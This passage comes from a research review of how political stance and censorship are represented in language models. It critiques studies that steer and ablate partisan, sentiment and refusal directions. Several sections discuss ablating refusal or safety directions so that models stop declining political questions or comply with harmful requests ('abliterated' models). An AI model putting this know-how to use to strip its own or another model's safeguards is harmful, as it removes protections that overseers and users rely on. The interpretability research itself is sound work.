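Steering sometimes changed whether the model gave a usable answer. Gurgurov and colleagues counted refusals and irrelevant answers together. In Turkish, a liberal push raised the average count from 0.6 to 32.8, about half the questionnaire, while an equally strong conservative push brought it close to zero. In Romanian, the conservative push had the larger effect, raising the count from 2.9 to 25.6, while the liberal push raised it only to 4.5. In English, the count never rose above 1.4.

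These figures suggest that pushing the model left can have side effects, but they are weak evidence that stance and refusal share a direction. If pushing left made the model refuse more in general, it should have done so in Romanian too. The count also combines refusals with irrelevant answers, so the model may have produced worse text in languages it was trained on less. The English result is closer to what we would expect if stance and refusal were separable, although the test contained only political statements and no harmful requests.

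### More than one left and right

A single left–right direction assumes that views on taxes, immigration, policing and religion go together. They often do in the US Congress, but a party can combine nationalism with a generous welfare state. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore split political opinion into four dimensions:

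| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

The study used 970 news headlines, with statements about each written by GPT-4o from opposing sides, to compute directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compared three methods. Probes averaged 92 to 96 per cent accuracy, depending on the model, and difference-in-means ranged from 64 to 92 per cent. The third method, which took the main axis of variation among the differences between paired statements, was the weakest and did little better than chance in several models.

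In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the four dimensions overlapped. The directions for economic equality, a left-wing value, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model separates these concepts over successive layers. However, both figures come from the weakest of the three methods, and the main axis of variation at layer 8 may have had little to do with politics.

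Probes trained on each of the four dimensions separately kept their accuracy on new material, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate. This is a practical reason to use four dimensions, but the test somewhat favoured them because the new material included questions from the 8values quiz, from which the dimensions were taken.

If stance has several dimensions, an overlap between refusal and one of them is easy to miss. Suppose that four stance directions p₁ to p₄ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their average, rescaled to length one, is

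p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 2

If the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the civil dimension and 0 with the other three, its cosine with p is only 0.2. Ablating refusal might then shift answers about policing and surveillance but not taxation, and an average over all political questions would show little of the change. Such an overlap is plausible because the civil dimension runs from liberty to authority, and many requests that models refuse concern weapons, crime and policing. Hu and colleagues did not test for it.

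Other evidence gives more support to the single axis. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined texts about globalisation and the economy separately in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On both subjects, left, centre and right texts fell roughly in order along one dominant direction, but the centre texts also formed a dense band at right angles to it. A centrist text therefore can't safely be treated as just the midpoint between left and right. This matters for the discussion below of a model's neutrality, which is a distinct way of writing.

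The studies broadly agree that political perspective appears from the middle layers onward. The most predictive heads in Kim and colleagues' models were mostly in the middle layers, and Hu and colleagues found that left and right statements overlap in early layers and separate after the middle. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) asked models to adopt liberal or conservative personas and found that representations consistent with the persona formed only in the second half of the network.

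### A partisan direction in the residual stream

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) is the study closest in method to the work on refusal. Tam looked for one direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted from 2016 to 2023, labelled by the member's party. When Tam asked the model to name the party behind a single tweet, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

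Tam found far more by training probes on the activations. Tam measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was close to chance in the first layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed above that in later layers. At layer 18, where Tam intervened, it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of training. Tam does not mention putting all of a politician's tweets in either the training set or the held-out set, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising individual politicians and their favourite subjects.

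The difference-in-means direction at the same layer had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the probe is also a single direction, and it separates the parties well. The uneven spread of activations is a simpler explanation for the gap.

Suppose party affiliation shifts two entries of the activation by 1 each. The first entry otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the second, independently, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference-in-means direction weights both entries equally, so noise from the second leaves the party averages only 0.2 standard deviations apart. A probe can put almost all its weight on the first entry and separate the averages by a full standard deviation. The probe can therefore outperform the difference-in-means direction even when one dimension is enough to separate the parties.

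The choice of texts also matters. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, difference-in-means reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 96 per cent for the probes. Their left-wing and right-wing statements were about the same headlines, which cancels out much of the variation in subject. Tweets from two parties, by contrast, differ in subject, tone and occasion as well as in stance.

### What steering along it does

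Tam steered the model on 150 unfinished sentences about contested subjects, with pushes of 15 to 30 per cent of the activation's length. The stance reversed for some prompts. The model completed a sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, by calling it more equitable and effective when pushed left and a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. It completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage with a study showing benefits for 41 million workers when pushed in one direction, and with a study showing a cost of $1,200 per family when pushed in the other.

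Tam calls the effects systematic and predictable but does not report how many of the 150 prompts changed stance, and the five printed examples do not all fit that description. On repealing Obamacare, steering left and steering right both produced text against repeal, and only the cited sources differed. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, steering left produced a warning against the idea, attributed to Barack Obama. Steering right produced text that called it a power grab by Trump and then argued that it would be constitutional. In a later paper, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes moved the text in the wrong direction.

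The steered model also invented quotations from real politicians, doctors and commentators, usually people on the side it was being pushed towards. Tam could not trace the quotations printed in the paper to anything those people had said. An edit aimed at stance may therefore have also made the text less truthful, which would be a worrying kind of entanglement. But the paper prints no output from the unedited model, so we can't tell how often it would have invented quotations without steering.

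Pushing the model left or right also changed its answers to some questions with no explicit political content. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, it listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its answers about what car to buy and how to power a home showed no partisan change.

### Why ablation left a lean

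In Tam's experiments, ablating the partisan direction often did not remove most of the model's partisanship, as it should have if partisanship worked like refusal in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. After ablation, the model described the politician Bernie Sanders in neutral biographical terms. But it still completed a sentence on Medicare for All with a conservative criticism, and one on repealing Obamacare with a warning of a public health crisis.

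Tam offers three explanations, and more than one could be true. The model's political lean may be spread through its weights instead of lying along one axis. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and ablation removes one of them. Or the layers after layer 18 may reconstruct the signal.

The third explanation is that refusal may look easier to remove than partisanship partly because researchers used a more thorough procedure to remove it. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer, so later layers could not write it back, while Tam ablated at one layer.

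Using a probe direction may also have contributed. In the example with two entries, the probe relies almost entirely on the first. Ablating the probe's direction removes the party difference in the first entry but leaves 99 per cent of the difference in the second. If later layers use the second entry, the average effect of party on the text will persist. The best direction for detecting a property is therefore not always the best one for removing it. A fair comparison with refusal would ablate a partisan direction at all layers and try both the difference-in-means direction and the probe direction.

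### What alignment training changes

None of this explains where a model's political lean comes from. One way to find out is to compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the version that has also had alignment training.

In an early study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models, ten times each. Most questionnaires placed most models left of centre. Five base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored near the centre, about where random answers would put them. The difference could mean that alignment training creates the lean, but Rozado calls the comparison inconclusive. Of the base models' responses, 42 per cent were invalid, against 11 per cent for the conversational models, and the automatic scoring matched Rozado's own reading of a sample of base-model answers only 56 per cent of the time.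 Rozado adds that a model can also score near the centre because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out.

GPT-4 gave invalid responses a third of the time, mostly refusals stating that it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated such questions up to ten times until the model chose an answer, so the scores describe only the answers models give when they don't refuse.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base version completed the political sentences with partisan views, but not always from the same side. For example, it called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct version gave balanced descriptions instead. The base version's mix of partisan views fits Rozado's suggestion that base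 models may score near the centre without being neutral.

Tam then measured each prompt's partisan score, which is its component along the probe direction from *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam took a second measure from a sparse autoencoder trained on the congressional tweets. In the earlier paper, five of the autoencoder's most heavily weighted features, which Tam calls policy features, had each responded almost entirely to one party's tweets, on subjects such as voting rights or attacks on the Biden administration.

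| Measure on 84 prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Distinct features active | 706 | 244 |
| Policy features active | Occasionally | Never |

The aligned model's scores span slightly less than a quarter of the base model's range. They also fall slightly on the Republican side of zero, although the text is balanced. Tam attributes this offset to the tweet data and to a feature for formal, numbered prose.

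Tam steered both models along individual features, using 12 prompts. When steered along the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model generated text calling federal diversity programmes a joke. The aligned model generated a description of what the programmes are designed to do, and its output was much the same when it was steered along a feature for progressive advocacy.

### Has the link been cut?

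Tam concludes from these results that alignment training leaves partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the model's text. If that were right, a stance direction would be trivially separable from refusal, and a researcher could edit it without changing anything a user sees.

The main difficulty is Tam's own earlier result that steering along the full probe direction changed the text of this same aligned model, sometimes from one side of an issue to the other. Tam cites that result as proof that the structure survives and that the neutrality is fragile. But if steering along the probe direction changes the text, alignment training has not cut the link between them. It would be more accurate to say that the training makes the model resist certain kinds of steering.

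Steering with a single feature also moved the partisan score much less than steering along the probe. With α at 6, the most effective feature moved the score by 1.46, while the probe moved it by 12. (Adding a unit vector with α at 6 should move the score by 6, so the scale is unclear. Even if the probe moved it by only 6, the feature would have about a quarter of the probe's effect.) The aligned model might therefore have changed its text if the single-feature steering had been stronger.

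On the other hand, 1.46 is not small compared with differences in ordinary text, since the average Republican and Democratic tweets in Tam's data are only 0.17 apart on the same score. The base model also received the same pushes, so if its text changed more often, the two models do respond differently. Tam reports no rates, so it is hard to say how often the base model's text changed. Of the three political examples printed for that model, only the one about diversity programmes being a joke reverses the stance of the unsteered text.

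Tam also notes that steering moves the partisan score identically in both models, and takes this to mean that the representations still respond but the text no longer does. The representations have to respond, because adding αv to any activation changes its component along the probe direction ω by α(v·ω) in any model. The identical shift is therefore not evidence of what either model does with the change.

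Tam fitted the probe only on the aligned model, which further weakens the comparison between the two models. The base model's activations vary more along the probe's axis, but that variation may not be partisan, and Tam warns in a footnote against reading the base model's scores as left or right. The paper nevertheless claims that alignment training compresses the partisan signal, and that it inherits the partisan direction rather than creating it. Both claims go further than that warning allows, and testing them would require a probe fitted on the base model. The range of scores is also sensitive to single prompts. The base model's maximum of 1.25, for example, comes from a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The standard deviation, which fell by about 70 per cent, is a more reliable measure.

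The policy features were inactive in the aligned model on these prompts, but this is a small change because they were rarely active in the base model either. There, the feature for attacks on Biden was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and another was active on six prompts, three of which were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. All five features are active when the aligned model reads partisan tweets, which is how Tam found them. But the 84 prompts show that an unfinished sentence about a political subject isn't enough to activate them.

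Prompt format may also explain the conflict between the two papers. In *The Neutral Mask*, the unedited aligned model responds to the words "Medicare for All would" by introducing the proposal, as an assistant would. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the same model continues the sentence in the style of a news article or opinion column, even with the partisan direction ablated. Chat models can behave differently depending on whether a prompt carries the markers of a conversation. Neither paper describes its prompt format, but the outputs suggest that the formats differed. If so, the link from the partisan direction to the text is intact when the model continues a document but may still be weak when it answers a user.

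*The Neutral Mask* included the full probe among its steering directions, but all the steered text it prints comes from single features. The decisive experiment would steer the aligned model along the full probe, in conversation, at strengths matched to those used on the base model. Until someone reports that, the evidence supports only the conclusion that alignment training changes how this model writes about politics by default and makes its text harder to shift with weak steering. The evidence also can't show which part of the training is responsible, because the Instruct model, unlike the base model, was trained both to follow instructions and on human feedback.

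### Balanced answers and refusals

The aligned model stays neutral by writing balanced text rather than by refusing. When given the unfinished sentence on abortion access, it called the subject complex and sensitive, then gave arguments on each side. Tam reports similar balance across the prompts and suggests that studies like Rozado's may find a left lean only because their questionnaires rule out such answers.

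If a model can write a balanced summary without strongly activating the refusal direction r, ablating r should have little effect on that summary. An abliterated version of Llama 3.1 could then comply with harmful requests and still list the arguments for and against abortion access.

A model may still use some of the same features to avoid taking sides as it does to refuse, and one of the 11 categories of refusal described earlier consisted of questions with no determinate answer. But many of those refusals survived ablation of a safety direction, so even if balance and refusal overlap, removing the usual refusal direction may leave much of the balance intact.

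In other cases, the model stays neutral by refusing to answer. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether higher taxes on the rich would have a positive or negative social impact, and steered it to the political right in layers 15 to 25. They then applied the model's final output matrix to the activations at each layer, which roughly shows the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. In the intermediate layers, the steered model favoured "negative". In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, which can lead the model to reply that the question is subjective and that it can't answer.

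Hu and colleagues call this guardrail behaviour and saw something similar in Llama-3-8B, which tended towards the word "neutral" when asked for political opinions. Steering against the political lean of the statement in the prompt made "neutral" more likely. The Mistral example comes from a single prompt, and nobody has shown that the refusal direction causes the switch in the last two layers. If it does, ablating that direction would allow the model to output the steered opinion, and what looked like a new political stance would be an existing one that was no longer suppressed.

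## Is a political direction more than sentiment, topic or style?

Researchers often find a stance direction by comparing texts from two political sides. If one side's texts are also angrier, cover different subjects or use more formal prose, the direction partly tracks sentiment, topic or style. Any overlap with refusal could then come from those differences rather than from political stance.

Even a small imbalance can matter. Suppose that a right-wing text differs from a left-wing one by 1 along a unit vector a, and a positive text differs from a negative one by 5 along a perpendicular unit vector e. If 60 per cent of the right-wing texts are positive but only 40 per cent of the left-wing ones, the difference-in-means before rescaling is

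a + (0.6 − 0.4) × 5e = a + e

The supposed stance direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both stance and sentiment. If the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.3 with sentiment and 0 with stance, its cosine with the supposed stance direction is 0.21, all of it from sentiment. Sentiment plausibly shifts activations more than stance does, since the largest dimension that Scherbakov and colleagues found among their concept directions ran from good to bad.

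### Sentiment

*Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence. Its example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" uses positive language to express a negative stance on Trump. Either side of a debate can use either kind of language:

| | Positive language | Negative language |
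|---|---|---|
| For gun control | "I'm so proud that our state banned these rifles." | "It's a disgrace that anyone can still buy these rifles." |
| Against gun control | "What a relief that the court struck down the rifle ban." | "The rifle ban is an insult to responsible owners." |

The target of the sentiment also matters. In US politics, a speaker who condemns a ban is usually on the right if the ban is on rifles and on the left if it is on abortion.

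Stance and sentiment are still correlated in ordinary text. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled more than 4,000 tweets for both and found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps to classify its stance but is not enough. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) tested two stance classifiers by replacing sentiment words with words of the opposite polarity. Both classifiers relied on sentiment, especially when the swap put negative words into a supportive text. A probe trained on stance labels could also learn to rely on sentiment.

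To check for this, researchers need a sentiment direction for comparison. The standard early study is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). They inserted adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible" into a template film review, recorded the activations at the adjective, and computed a direction in five ways. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

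They then tested the direction on real film reviews that Pythia-2.8b, another early open model, had classified correctly. Ablating the direction at every layer and token cut accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, where chance is 50. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

Much of this effect came from words and punctuation with no sentiment of their own. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the model gathers a phrase's sentiment at a later comma, full stop or name and reads it from there. So recording activations at a neutral token, such as the final full stop, doesn't keep sentiment out of a stance direction.

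Newer work studies many emotions instead of a single sentiment axis. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which extends that work to open models, reports that there were 171 emotion vectors and that their main axes were valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to intense).

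Estimates of how much models depend on such directions vary widely. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, derived a valence axis from about 50 short passages for each of nine emotion categories. Ablating it lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while ablating random directions lowered it by less than 1 point on average. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. This lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random spaces did, and on film reviews the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was small even though a probe given only the eight emotion scores classified the tweets with 89 to 91 per cent accuracy.

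The choice of control may explain part of the disagreement. Ablating a random direction usually changes activations very little, because they have only a small component along it. Radwan gave the random directions the same length as the valence axis, but this doesn't equalise how much ablation removes. Khan and colleagues used a stricter comparison, matching the size of the change. But where activations had a larger component in the emotion space than in the random space, matching meant removing only part of the emotion component. They also intervened at only one layer, so later layers could have restored the signal.

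Subtracting the sentiment component from a contaminated stance direction p, which leaves p − (p·e)e, may not remove all of the sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, with good and bad outcomes for each of four tones and four audiences. The average difference between good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction for every group of texts, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But removing that direction left 83 to 91 per cent of the length of the typical difference between a single good version and its bad counterpart. Part of the remainder varied with tone and audience, and some of it presumably reflects the events themselves. A stance direction could be perpendicular to the shared sentiment direction and still contain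 some of this remainder, so it is safer to balance the texts for sentiment before computing the stance direction.

Frank ran a control test on a political direction, but the test concerned political sensitivity and refusal rather than stance. In five models, Frank ablated a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random direction at six layers each, and counted how often the models refused political questions. None of these control ablations changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points, while ablating the political direction reportedly ended refusals in every model.

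The control results are reassuring but based on few refusals. The largest change was from 3 refusals to 7 out of 48, after ablating sentiment at one layer of Phi-4-mini. The paper calls this a single prompt flip, but the count rose by four. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 2 of 48 prompts without ablation, and one control changed that count by 2, as much as ending all refusals would have. Qwen3-8B gives the best test because it refused 17 of 72 prompts. No control changed that count by more than 2, but even a political direction built from a broad set of topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6 to about 18 per cent.

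Emotion can also affect refusal directly. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that steering along the arousal axis could raise or lower refusal rates in three models, while random directions had no systematic effect. This is compatible with Frank's result, because adding a direction can push activations beyond their usual range, while ablation only removes what is there. But if the texts from one political side are calm and those from the other are heated, a stance direction computed from them might change refusal through arousal alone.

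Sentiment can also distort measurements of a steered model's slant, since researchers often ask another model to rate its output. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) estimated how sentiment towards political subjects affects the ideology label given to a news article. The 9,830 articles came from AllSides, whose experts rate articles as left, centre or right. More positive sentiment towards Donald Trump moved the labels to the right, by an estimated 0.14 of a category for the experts (just short of statistical significance), 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama had also scored the sentiment, which might have inflated its figure, but that can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. If steering makes a model warmer towards one party's politicians, an automated judge may therefore report a larger ideological shift than a person would.

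### Topic

A probe that separates political prompts from other prompts may not have learned anything specific to politics. Frank's probes separated political prompts from controls perfectly, but they did equally well at separating food from technology and at fitting shuffled labels (see the first section). The result was the same for science versus history and geography versus music at all 12 layers tested in Qwen3-8B.

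Perfect scores on Frank's 48 prompts would have been possible with 47 dimensions instead of 4,096. In d dimensions, a plane can split d + 1 points into two groups in every possible way if the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on).

Frank's average accuracy of 93.8 to 100 per cent on topics left out of training is more informative, though the test groups were small. The paper gives their size as 2 to 8 prompts, but some scores, such as 81 per cent for GLM-4-9B on Tiananmen, would require more (13 out of 16, for example). Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance was 79 per cent in GLM-4-9B and 83 per cent in Phi-4-mini, though the other six models stayed within 6 points of their best-layer accuracy.

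The held-out test shows that Frank's six sensitive topics share something that the controls lack. That could be political sensitivity or a connection to China, since all six topics concern China. A probe that only detected references to China would pass the test unless enough of the controls also mention it. The labels mark only sensitivity, so the test also can't show whether the probe distinguishes between political sides.

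Topic is a bigger problem for stance directions based on party labels. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models used words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" to infer a person's politics from conversations about cars and music. The partisan probe in *The Amplifying Mirror*, which Tam trained on tweets labelled by party, could have learned similar cues. That would fit the odd finding that steering with the probe changed which cities the model recommended moving to.

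To check whether a direction captures political stance, researchers can compare two sides of the same question, as Hu and colleagues did with opposing statements about each headline, and then test the direction on questions left out of training. A real stance direction should place support for a higher minimum wage and support for gun control at the same end, even if the training texts never mentioned guns.

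In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a causal version of this test on neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics, and looked for neurons whose activity differed between the two versions. About 4.35 per cent of neurons differed on all six topics, and another 0.65 per cent were specific to particular topics. They copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, which mostly leaned left. Copying the activity of the neurons shared by all six topics moved answers to the right across topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected their own topic.

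This is good evidence that models have some shared mechanism for stance across topics. But the general group of neurons was almost seven times larger, which might account for some of its broader effect. If the right-leaning training answers had a similar tone on every topic, the general neurons could also encode tone as well as stance. Freezing them during fine-tuning on one topic reduced the unwanted shift on other topics by only 20 per cent on average, so most of that shift did not depend on changing those neurons.

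### Style

The clearest example of style affecting a political score comes from Tam's *The Neutral Mask*, where the aligned model scored slightly on the Republican side of zero despite writing balanced text. To explain the average score of 0.169, Tam split it into parts. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation h from a constant vector b, called the decoder bias, and a set of features with strengths zᵢ and directions dᵢ, leaving an error ε. The component of h along the probe direction ω is therefore

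h·ω = b·ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

| Part of the score | Average over 84 prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The decoder bias is the same for every prompt, so it can't reflect a political lean in the model's response to any of them. Tam interprets it as the position of the average congressional tweet on the partisan axis, because the autoencoder was trained on those tweets. That doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The average Democratic tweet scored −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080, so the average of all tweets must lie between those values, but the bias scored 0.114. A learned bias need not equal the average of the training data, and its sign may have no political meaning.

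Feature 32143 made the largest contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts. Tam examined the 20 tweets that activated it most and found numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Eighteen of the tweets came from Republicans. The feature appears to track formal, itemised prose, which the aligned model also tends to write. It counts as Republican because Republicans more often wrote that way in the data.

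This feature pushes the score to the right by about 0.03, which is 14 per cent of the combined rightward push of 0.232 from about 34 features. About 30 features push the score to the left by a combined 0.191. Tam reports that the feature supplies 79 per cent of the features' total, but this makes it sound more dominant than it is, because the total is the small difference between those two sums. A shift of 0.03 is still almost a fifth of the gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets, so two texts with the same politics could get noticeably different scores because one is a numbered list.

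One could test directly whether a stance direction tracks style by rewriting each argument in several styles and checking whether its score changes. Du and colleagues showed that tone can vary independently of sentiment inside a model. When they steered Llama along tone directions with the shared sentiment direction removed, blind judges found the steered text a better match for the target tone in 93 per cent of comparisons, and 99 per cent of outputs kept the requested sentiment. Removing sentiment from a stance direction would therefore not remove style.

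### What a study must show before calling a direction "stance"

Frank ranks evidence about a direction in four levels: the direction separates the training prompts, it generalises to held-out categories, changing it alters behaviour, and the way the edit fails shows what else the direction encodes. For stance, the second level requires texts in which both sides use positive and negative language in the same proportions, cover the same questions and write in the same styles. In the example with a and e, the sentiment term is zero when both sides have the same share of positive text. The direction should still separate the two sides on questions left out of training.

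At the third level, the best test uses proposals that the left and right view in opposite ways. Steering to the right should make a model more critical of gun control and more favourable to gun rights. A sentiment direction would move both answers the same way, a topic direction would change how often the model brings up guns, and a style direction would change the prose. Random directions that change the activations by the same amount should have none of these effects.

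Few published results show whether a political direction is more than sentiment. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering reversed the model's stance on Medicare for All and a $15 minimum wage. The American left favours both policies, so a direction that only made text more positive when steered left and more negative when steered right could have had the same effect. Repealing Obamacare is a better test because the right favours it, but steering either way produced text against repeal, which fits neither a political nor a sentiment explanation.

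The direction found by Kim and colleagues is less likely to reflect only sentiment, topic or style, because their prompts differed only in the politician's name. The model might still associate some names with more negative text than others, and sentiment could have influenced GPT-4o's ratings of the steered essays.

Researchers who compare a political direction with refusal should also report the cosines between refusal and directions for sentiment, arousal and formality in the same model and layer. If stance overlaps with refusal only through one of those attributes, balancing the texts for that attribute should remove the overlap.

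## Do political and safety refusals share a mechanism?

A model may decline a request because an answer would help someone cause harm, or because the question is political. If both kinds of refusal depend on the same direction, a researcher can't remove one and keep the other. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese models, which often decline questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The political directions in these experiments therefore track sensitive topics rather than left or right positions, so they provide only indirect evidence about stance.

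### The angle between political sensitivity and harm

Frank compared the political-sensitivity direction described earlier with a safety direction in five models. The safety direction was the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless requests, computed from 120 pairs on subjects such as fraud, violence and drugs. The table gives the cosine between the two directions at different depths.

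| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| 32–36 | – | – | – | −0.02 | −0.06 |

In the first four models, the directions are close to perpendicular at almost every depth. The 95 per cent intervals contain zero in all four, and none that Frank quotes extends above 0.11, the figure already given for Qwen3-8B. These intervals rule out a large overlap, though they can't prove that the directions are exactly perpendicular. The cosines are also well below those typical of two real concepts, so political sensitivity and harm are unusually distinct in these models.

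In GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the political and safety directions started at 0.93 and fell to about zero in the late layers. Frank suggests that the model may reuse its detection of harm for a few narrow political topics. With broader political prompts, Frank found a cosine of 0.16, but the interval ran from −0.16 to 0.30. The estimate of the political direction behind the 0.93 was also imprecise. When Frank resampled its 48 prompts, the new directions had cosines of 0.55 to 0.80 with the original, compared with more than 0.95 in most layers of Qwen3-8B. If that range includes the early layers, GLM's original political direction was closer to the safety direction than to the resampled political directions. This could happen if early activations vary mostly along one axis, such as prompt length, and both sets of prompts happened to be unbalanced along it.

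### Why eight pairs misled

Frank's first analysis used only eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and its results were very different from those with 120 pairs. In Yi, which never refused a political question in English, the cosine between the political and safety directions was 0.83 with eight pairs, which would have suggested a shared mechanism. With 120 pairs, it was 0.06. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from as much as 0.45 to 0.06, while in GLM's early layers it rose from −0.11 to 0.93. The safety directions computed from eight and 120 pairs had a cosine of only 0.19 to 0.44 with each other.

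Frank attributes the errors to noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. But noise alone would usually make a cosine too small. Write the estimated safety direction, before rescaling, as δ + ε, where δ is the true difference and ε is the error. Its cosine with the political direction p is

(δ·p + ε·p) / ‖δ + ε‖

If the error ε spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions, ε·p stays close to zero while ‖δ + ε‖ grows, so the cosine shrinks. The cosine can reach 0.83 when the true value is near zero only if most of the error lies along p. That can happen when the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in a way that also separates political prompts from their controls, such as whether they mention a government.

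Frank's resampling supports the same conclusion. When Frank drew random sets of eight pairs from the larger collection, the cosines for Yi fell in an interval only 0.10 wide, so eight pairs picked at random would almost never have produced 0.83. The original eight must have differed in kind from the rest, and adding more pairs like them would not have corrected the error, so the variety of the prompts probably matters as much as their number.

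Even a reliable angle between the political and safety directions would not establish whether the two refusals share a mechanism. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, Frank did not select the safety direction by its effect on refusal, so that direction may represent harmfulness more than refusal. If so, the near-zero cosines show that models detect sensitive topics and harmful requests separately. Both kinds of detection could still lead to the same later step that produces a refusal.

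### Ablation in four models

Ablation gives more direct evidence because it tests what each direction does. Frank ablated the political and safety directions and had people classify the models' answers to political questions. This table combines the results for GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, with 32 answers in each column.

| Type of answer | Unedited | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
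|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong, empty or garbled | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Frank concludes that ablating the political direction removes censorship and lets these models answer factually, but the ablation raised the number of accurate or partly factual answers only from 20 to 24 out of 32. Accurate answers alone rose from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent, a difference of two answers. Ablating the safety direction instead raised the combined number to 25.

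The panel also shows little about refusal, because all but one of the unedited answers fall into the four categories, so at most one was a refusal. Frank separately found that ablating the political direction ended refusals, but for these three models that finding is based on only 10 refusals in 144 questions.

Frank also cites the ablations as evidence that editing the political direction leaves safety behaviour intact, but the published results cover only political questions. To test the claim, Frank would also have had to give the edited models harmful requests.

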